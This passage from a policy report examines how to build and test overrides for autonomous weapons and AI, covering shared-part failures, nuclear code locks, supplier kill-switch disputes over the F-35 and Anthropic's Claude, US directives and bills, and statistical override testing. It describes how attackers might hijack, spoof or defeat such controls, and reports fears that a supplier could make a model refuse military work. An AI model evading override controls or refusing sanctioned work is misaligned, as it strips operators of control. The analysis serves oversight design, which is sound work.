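| Add a third channel that shares the same part | 0.100% |
| Make both channels fail half as often | 0.052% |
| Cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth | 0.020% |

The third channel adds little protection because it works through the same chip. It would be better to add a second switch to the firing circuit, controlled by a chip from another maker, since either switch can stop the shot by staying open.

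These figures cover only accidental failures. An attacker will look for a single part whose loss defeats both channels. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of defeating any part they study. They would defeat two separate channels 4% of the time. If both channels depend on one chip, the attacker can target that chip, and the chance rises to at least 20%. This risk would not show up in the chip's maintenance log.

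Designers therefore have to deliberately search for shared parts. Spotorno and colleagues say that sensors, signal processing, hardware, data and software tools all need a common-cause analysis. They add that the safety value of a simple backup controller also depends on this kind of independence. The patrol drone's radio order and timer share a battery as well as the lock. They may also share a maintenance laptop and the technician who loads the keys, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram.

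Buying different parts from different suppliers reduces the overlap, but Vignard warns that systems with different code may interact unexpectedly, and that testing them together is slow and expensive. Variety is probably still worth it for an override, because the software is small enough that an army could afford to have another team write a second version. An army can seldom afford that for the AI.

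### What nuclear locks teach

Nuclear weapons raised a similar problem decades ago. Political leaders wanted them always to work when properly ordered and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan wrote that meeting both demands was impossible for the military commands in charge of the weapons.

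In testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) explained that measures that address one side of the dilemma can worsen the other. If junior commanders have authority to launch, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by striking first, but an officer who is confused in battle is more likely to launch by mistake. An override involves the same trade-off, because every extra condition for firing also makes the weapon more likely to fail when soldiers need it.

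The best-known safeguard on the "never" side is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The earliest were little more than locks on the firing system. Some later designs encrypt information the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief who gets past the lock still lacks that information. Some weapons also ruin themselves if they detect tampering.

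Much of this carries over to drones. The weapon stays locked unless someone supplies the code, so losing contact with headquarters doesn't arm it. The lock is part of the weapon, so a thief would still need the code. The troops guarding a weapon need not know its code, so they can hold it without having the authority to use it. As a related precaution, two officers in a US missile crew must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both.

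*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces how nuclear engineers came to treat safety, security and use control as three disciplines, dealing roughly with accidents, theft and unauthorised use. An override needs all three kinds of expertise, because an engineer who has made a lock safe in a crash may not have considered what someone could do with a stolen code.

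The comparison fails in an important way, though. A permissive action link blocks a weapon's use only until someone enters the code, while an override has to stop a drone that is already flying with permission. Expiring authorisation narrows this difference, since the drone needs a new approval every ten minutes.

Another difference is time. A ship's gun that needed a code from the capital would be useless against a missile six seconds away, so the captain needs some authority granted in advance. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares nuclear command with cyber defence and concludes that defenders in both may also need such authority to act quickly.

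Armies also guard nuclear weapons closely, but they expect to lose drones, some of them to enemies with good laboratories. A drone's lock therefore has to stay secure even after an enemy has taken an identical one apart. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a drone may also choose its own targets, using software that its maker keeps updating.

### Off switches in other hands

Anyone who gains control of a remote off switch can disarm the weapon's owner. The danger grows with the number of weapons a single order can stop. If headquarters can ground 100 drones with one message, an intruder at headquarters can do the same just before an attack. The army could let any operator stop one drone but require two officers at separate consoles to stop them all. A fleet-wide stop could also lapse after 30 minutes unless both officers renewed it, so that one forged order couldn't ground the drones for longer.

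It is harder to decide whether a supplier or an exporting state should have a switch. The supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous flaw, and could stop every affected weapon within minutes. An exporting state could disable weapons that an enemy had captured. It could also disable weapons that the buyer had turned on civilians, whom a switch held by the buyer would not protect.

A supplier's switch, however, makes every customer's weapons depend on keys that the customers can't guard or inspect. An attacker who stole those keys could disable all the weapons at once. The supplier or exporting state might also use the switch in a dispute over money or policy. A buyer who fears this has a reason to disable the switch, and could damage a useful safety override by doing so.

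These worries produced two public disputes in 2025 and 2026. In neither has anyone shown that a remote off switch exists.

#### The F-35

In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reported that there was no evidence of such a switch. Belgium's defence chief had no indication that remote disabling was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry stated that nobody could block its jets from outside. Both governments had an interest in defending the aircraft they had chosen, but the public evidence supports them.

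The buyers' dependence on American support is much better documented. According to TWZ, many sealed components must go back to approved facilities for repair. Before a mission, the jets load files describing enemy air defences. These files rely on work in US laboratories and reach the aircraft through a US-designed network. Without this support, the jets could fly for a while with much weaker capabilities, but would then start to become unusable. In *There Is No Kill Switch*, the Pentagon's F-35 office responded to fears that Washington would withhold support by promising all users "full functionality".

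The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets that Turkey had already paid for. Israel is the only country to have negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the US network, install its own software and do its heaviest maintenance independently.

Withholding support takes much longer to work than flipping a switch and can't stop a jet in the air, but it leaves no single command for an attacker to steal. The network that delivers the support could still let attackers in, and TWZ has warned that they could use it to feed in false information or disrupt operations.

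In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that an F-35 could be jailbroken "just like an iPhone", as TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* reported. He presumably meant that owners could change the jet's software without American approval. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the claim. Even if it is true, owners who changed the software would still need spare parts.

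#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The second dispute involved Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon used on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An internal memo warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain backdoors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

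The evidence before that court did not support the claim about backdoors. Anthropic stated that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running in the military's secure systems, and the judge noted that the Pentagon had not rebutted this. The government's lawyer knew of no way for Anthropic to change the model without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit to find one was still under way. Anthropic later told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

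The government's lawyer suggested that Anthropic might manipulate future updates to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. This was the government's better argument, and it is a sensible worry about any software supplier. But the judge pointed out that the Pentagon had not explained why Anthropic posed a greater risk than other companies that regularly update their products. Requiring the army to test and sign each update itself would deal with much of the problem.

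The Pentagon also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception to the company's limits. In an emergency, waiting for an answer could stop an operation much as an off switch would. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operational decisions.

On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the Pentagon's designation because the law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, which also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

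The appeals court's majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. It held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse work that the military considered necessary, and that the company's motives did not matter (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge warned that the government could now use the supply chain risk label against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

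A trained refusal differs from a remote switch because nobody can operate it from a distance and the buyer can test for it before deployment, though the tests may not cover the situation in which the refusal matters. It is a poor substitute for an override because it relies on the same model that an attacker may have altered.

The ruling could affect many suppliers besides AI companies. National Law Review says the government could now treat a supplier as a risk just because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. US policy is also moving toward treating supplier control as a risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or alter AI the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval.

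#### A workable division

Most buyers would probably do best to have their own commanders hold the stop keys. The supplier would send signed warnings about flaws, and the commanders would decide whether to ground the weapons. This is slower than letting the supplier stop the weapons itself, and it does not protect civilians from a buyer who misuses them.

An exporting state could recover some of that protection by issuing operating keys that expire after several months. It could then refuse to renew them for a government that bombed civilians, but it could not stop a weapon during a battle. The buyer would still depend on the exporter, and if an enemy destroyed the office that issued the keys, the weapons would stop working when the current keys expired.

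## What governments require and how overrides are tested

An army may know how to build a good override and still leave it out to save money, weight or time. Governments can prevent this by requiring overrides and tests that show they work. The United States has published some of the most detailed requirements.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Because it is policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Four of its provisions come close to requiring an override.

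| Requirement | Effect on the patrol drone | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else end them or get more operator input | A drone about to chase a truck out of its square must stop or ask | A spoofed drone may compute that it is still inside the square |
| Give operators clear procedures for deactivating functions | The console needs an obvious "hold fire" control | Jamming can still block the order |
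| Include appropriate anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity | The weapon's lock needs protection from the AI's computer | "Appropriate" leaves the level of protection open |
| Be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | Some way to stop the drone must exist | A hijacked drone may look normal until it fires |

The time and area rule is probably the most useful, because it applies whatever caused the problem. Under this rule, a drone that reaches a limit while its link is jammed has to end the attack, because it can't get more operator input.

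The directive requires designers to reduce unintended attacks, whatever their cause, to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging targets. It does not require a weapon to recognise a cyber attack as such.

The headquarters recommender probably falls outside most of these rules, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The last requirement in the table still applies, because it comes from ethical principles that cover all the Pentagon's AI.

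Three senior officials must normally review and approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts defences for crewed ships and bases, and operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels from other machines or munitions. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The patrol drone hunts trucks, so it would need the review. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review; their designers must still provide the controls in the table.

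The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version removed that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon.

### The missing clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense directive of 2012 also restricted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", they could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but they could not select and engage others.

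The 2023 version drops this clause, so the limit is no longer explicit in US policy. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would still normally need senior review, as it would have under the 2012 version. But the 2012 clause also made designers of semi-autonomous weapons plan for a lost link. The 2023 definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do, so a drone could more easily avoid scrutiny if nobody had thought about how it would behave out of contact.

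Neither version would have required the patrol drone to hold fire, because the drone is an autonomous weapon and the clause covered only semi-autonomous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would restore the clause and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which would make holding fire after a lost link a legal duty.

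The bill's wording has two problems. It limits weapons out of contact to targets that an operator has "previously selected", but it seems to let the operator select a whole class of target. If an operator had chosen "enemy tanks" before the link failed, the drone might still be free to hunt tanks on its own. The clause also makes no exception for an uncrewed ship under missile attack, so a ship that lost contact with its operators would have to hold fire.

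### The presidential memorandum

NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, requires military AI to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no time limit, so corrective action could mean an immediate stop or a software patch a week later. A patch would come too late for the patrol drone's operator, who has 15 seconds.

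The memorandum's rule that outsiders must not be able to disable military AI covers enemies as well as suppliers. Contracts can hold suppliers to the rule but cannot stop an enemy from jamming a system, so for enemies the rule is more an engineering goal than a requirement an army could prove it had met. The rule does not prevent the military from having its own override.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. There was no sign of a published revision by early December, although an unpublished one may exist.

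The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance on setting up the autonomous warfare command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. For now, the 2023 directive is the best public guide to what the command's weapons must be able to do.

### Bills in Congress

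Congress could turn parts of this policy into law. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would require that human operators keep a means to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. Each approval of a weapon would last three years.

The bill's exemptions go further than the directive's. It would exempt operator-supervised missile defences from its stop requirement as well as its reviews. This may make little difference in practice, because the bill defines operator-supervised weapons as ones that operators can override.

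A more important exemption covers weapons that nobody watches continuously, if the Secretary of Defense finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify Congress's defence committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days. If none objected, the bill would not require any means of stopping the weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), addresses interference most directly. It calls for fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". But jamming removes the radio link that a remote pilot needs for manual control. The bill allows for this by requiring the mechanisms only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A requirement for a tested fallback state would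 suit drones better, because the fallback would still work without a link.

According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill largely follows Coons and Reed's bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It would require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would help designers estimate how often overrides trigger falsely.

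The House bill deals with systems like the headquarters recommender. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions on using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that in June the House voted 224 to 198 against the terms for debating its bill. In July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to take up its own version, voting 50 to 46. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and the text's prospects were uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

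Any bill that does not pass will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Its proposals may well return, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

### NATO, Britain, China and the United Nations

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle close to the Pentagon's, that allies should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. The strategy separately calls for protecting AI from interference and sabotage, but does not specify what a system should do when that protection fails.

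In its 2022 policy, Britain rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. That involvement need not include a person who supervises the weapon in real time and can stop it. Britain argues that such supervision could needlessly restrict some systems, such as a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles.

China's 2022 paper for the United Nations talks takes the strictest position, at least in its wording. China would accept autonomous weapons only if humans could suspend them at any time, which no radio-controlled weapon can guarantee under jamming. But the ban it proposes is narrow. The paper lists five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. The paper seems to intend that a weapon must have all five to be banned. If so, a maker could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even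 one that seldom works.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members endorsed 11 non-binding principles in 2019. Under one of these, states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they acquire new weapons. Under the principles, humans also remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but no principle requires an override.

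Since then an expert group has worked on elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that runs up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

| Text | Must humans be able to stop the system? | How it treats interference | Status in early December 2026 |
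|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Requires protection and tests, with no rule for lost links | US policy, revision ordered |
| NSPM-11 | They must be able to take "corrective action" | Bars outsiders from disabling military AI | US policy |
| Coons–Reed bill | Yes, with broad exemptions | Requires cyber tests | Not law |
| Kelly bill | Yes, where the design allows | Calls for manual control under jamming or spoofing | Not law |
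| Schiff bill | Yes | Limits which targets a weapon may attack after losing contact | Not law |
| Senate defence bill | Yes | Calls for fail-safe manual control | Not law |
| NATO strategy | Yes | Calls for protection in general terms | Agreed principles |
| British policy | Only suitable human involvement | Requires reliable and secure systems | National policy |
| Chinese paper | Yes, at any time | Only in general terms | Negotiating position |
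| UN principles | Only human responsibility | Mentions hacking and spoofing | Non-binding |

### Whether overrides should be compulsory

Opponents of a compulsory override can argue that it would let the enemy stop an attack by jamming. Suppose an army sends 100 attack drones and jamming cuts the links to 60 of them. If the law makes those 60 hold fire, only 40 can attack, and the army would need to send 250 for 100 to attack. Soldiers who were counting on the drones could die. Because the law would be public, the enemy could learn how the drones respond to jamming without capturing one.

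The other side might also fight without such a rule. The revised American targeting doctrine warns that faster combat and rivals' use of AI may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous systems, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A compulsory pause could be fatal for a ship with six seconds before a missile hits.

These are good arguments against making every weapon stop, but an override need not stop the weapon. The ship's fallback could be to keep firing at fast objects inside a set zone. A law could require every weapon to have a tested fallback state and let the people who know the weapon decide what that state is. Armies also lose lives when nobody stops a weapon in time, as in 2003, when Patriot crews killed three people on their own side.

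If the rules are flexible, an army in a hurry might declare that its fallback is to carry on as before. The law could therefore require evidence that the fallback does less harm than carrying on, both to civilians and to the army's own troops. For attack drones, holding fire will often meet that requirement. It may not when the drones are the only protection for soldiers under attack, which is a reason to let commanders choose a different fallback before such a mission.

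The Coons–Reed bill would let the Secretary waive the stop requirement for a weapon that makes fewer mistakes alone than under supervision. That seems unwise, because safety in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety under attack. A recogniser that errs on one target in 1,000 with sound data might err on every target after someone alters its model file. A stop would be worth having for such an attack, even if operators hardly ever used it.

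### Four ways to test an override

Legally requiring an override does little unless somebody checks that it works. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.

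The directive also provides for new tests when engineers add or change an "operating state", meaning what the system is doing at a given moment. A fallback state fits this definition. So if engineers change the patrol drone's wait before flying home from one minute to ten, testers may have to test it again.

**Simulated faults** are the cheapest way to start testing. Engineers connect the drone's real computers to a simulated flight, then freeze a sensor, stop a clock or corrupt a message. This method covers only the faults they thought to list. If the drone has 12 important parts, each of which can fail in four ways during any of ten mission stages, there are 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 single faults, and engineers can test them all. Testing every pair of faults in different parts during the same stage takes 10,560 runs, which is possible in simulation but not in the air.

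Hostile test teams look for weaknesses by acting as the enemy and choosing their own methods. In the tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. The team testing the patrol drone should try both to trigger the override and to defeat it. It should also have the drone's design documents, since a real enemy may capture a drone and study it. The Kelly bill would require independent tests of this kind, including jamming, spoofing and lost communications, before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision.

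**Trials with the link cut** show what the aircraft does when nobody can reach it. Testers should cut the link at awkward moments, such as two seconds before the countdown ends or during the final approach. They should also test partial failures, such as losing only the signal from the drone to the console. The heartbeat still reaches the drone, so nothing triggers it to hold fire, but the operator's screen is frozen and the operator may not know that the drone has announced a target. These trials need a practice weapon and a safety pilot with a separate radio, because the override may fail.

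**Trials without warning** measure how people respond to an attack they don't expect. Operators who know when an attack is coming will watch for it, so testers can hide 20 staged attacks among 200 routine training missions and tell only the safety staff. Ten attacks on each of 30 operators are weaker evidence than one attack on each of 300, because operators are less surprised after their first.

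### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Staged attacks with no override, divided by all staged attacks | Staging only obvious attacks, such as jamming |
| False triggers | Overrides with no attack under way, divided by flight hours | Flying only in good weather |
| Time to a fallback state | From the start of interference until, for example, the weapon's lock closes | Reporting only the average |
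| Success with one part compromised | Trials in which the override works while testers control one part, divided by all such trials | Switching the part off instead of making it send false data |

Testers need to measure missed attacks and false alarms at the same alarm setting. Otherwise a drone's maker could advertise the fast detection of a sensitive setting together with the rare false alarms of a cautious one, even though no single setting provides both.

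Average times can also be misleading. The trained operator's average was within the deadline, but about one stop in six came too late. The share of stops made in time is more informative.

For the last measure, testers take control of one part at a time, such as the AI's computer, the console or the satellite receiver. The drone can detect a dead receiver more easily than one that reports a plausible false position. If the override fails only when testers control the chip that operates the weapon's lock, engineers know where to add a second switch.

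### Why 300 successes are not enough

Suppose testers try the override 300 times and it works every time. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an override's failure rate p is 1% and the number of trials n is 300, its chance of passing every trial is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An override with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that an override that passes all 300 trials has a failure rate below 1%.

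After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. If one trial fails, supporting a 1% limit takes 473 trials in total instead of 300.

The same shortcut works for false triggers. In the quiet sector, the drone needs to raise no more than about one every 200 flight hours. Testers can show with 95% confidence that it meets that rate by flying it for about 600 hours with no attack and no false triggers.

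These numbers are hard to reach with real aircraft. At five trials a day, 300 trials take 60 flying days, so an army that updated the drone's software every month could not finish testing one version before the next arrived. This is another reason to change the override's own software rarely, so that its test results stay valid for longer. Simulation is faster, but its results depend on how accurate the model is. Jäger and colleagues found that their real delivery robot broke a limit it had always kept in simulation.

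A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the trials resemble real use. That can be roughly true of accidents, but an attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the drone can meet 1,000 equally likely combinations of weather, height, jamming direction and mission stage, and the override fails in five of them, or 0.5% of random trials. The override would still have a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 random trials.

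In ordinary use, this override would fail about once in 200 times. An enemy who discovers one of the five bad combinations can wait for it or create it, and the override will then fail every time. The test correctly measured the failure rate under random conditions, but that rate hardly applies to this enemy. Running 3,000 random trials would very probably expose the five combinations, but not a weakness that appears only when someone sends a particular sequence of messages.

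Testers therefore have to search for the worst case instead of sampling at random. A team playing the attacker can start from the trials in which the override was slowest, change one condition at a time, and keep the changes that slow it further. If the team finds nothing, it should report how many people searched, for how long and with what access. "Four specialists with the design documents found no way past the lock in six weeks" is more useful to a commander than a percentage, although an enemy with more money and time might still succeed.

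For the simplest parts, engineers can check every possible state instead of relying on search. The chip that controls the weapon's lock, for example, may have only a few dozen states, so they can confirm that the lock never opens without a valid order. This check assumes that the chip matches its design and that nobody has stolen the key. The recogniser has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

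When a test team finds a flaw, engineers have to fix it and have the team test the system again, since the repair may fail or open another gap. GAO described one weapon programme that had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

Repeated testing also takes staff. The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational-testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.
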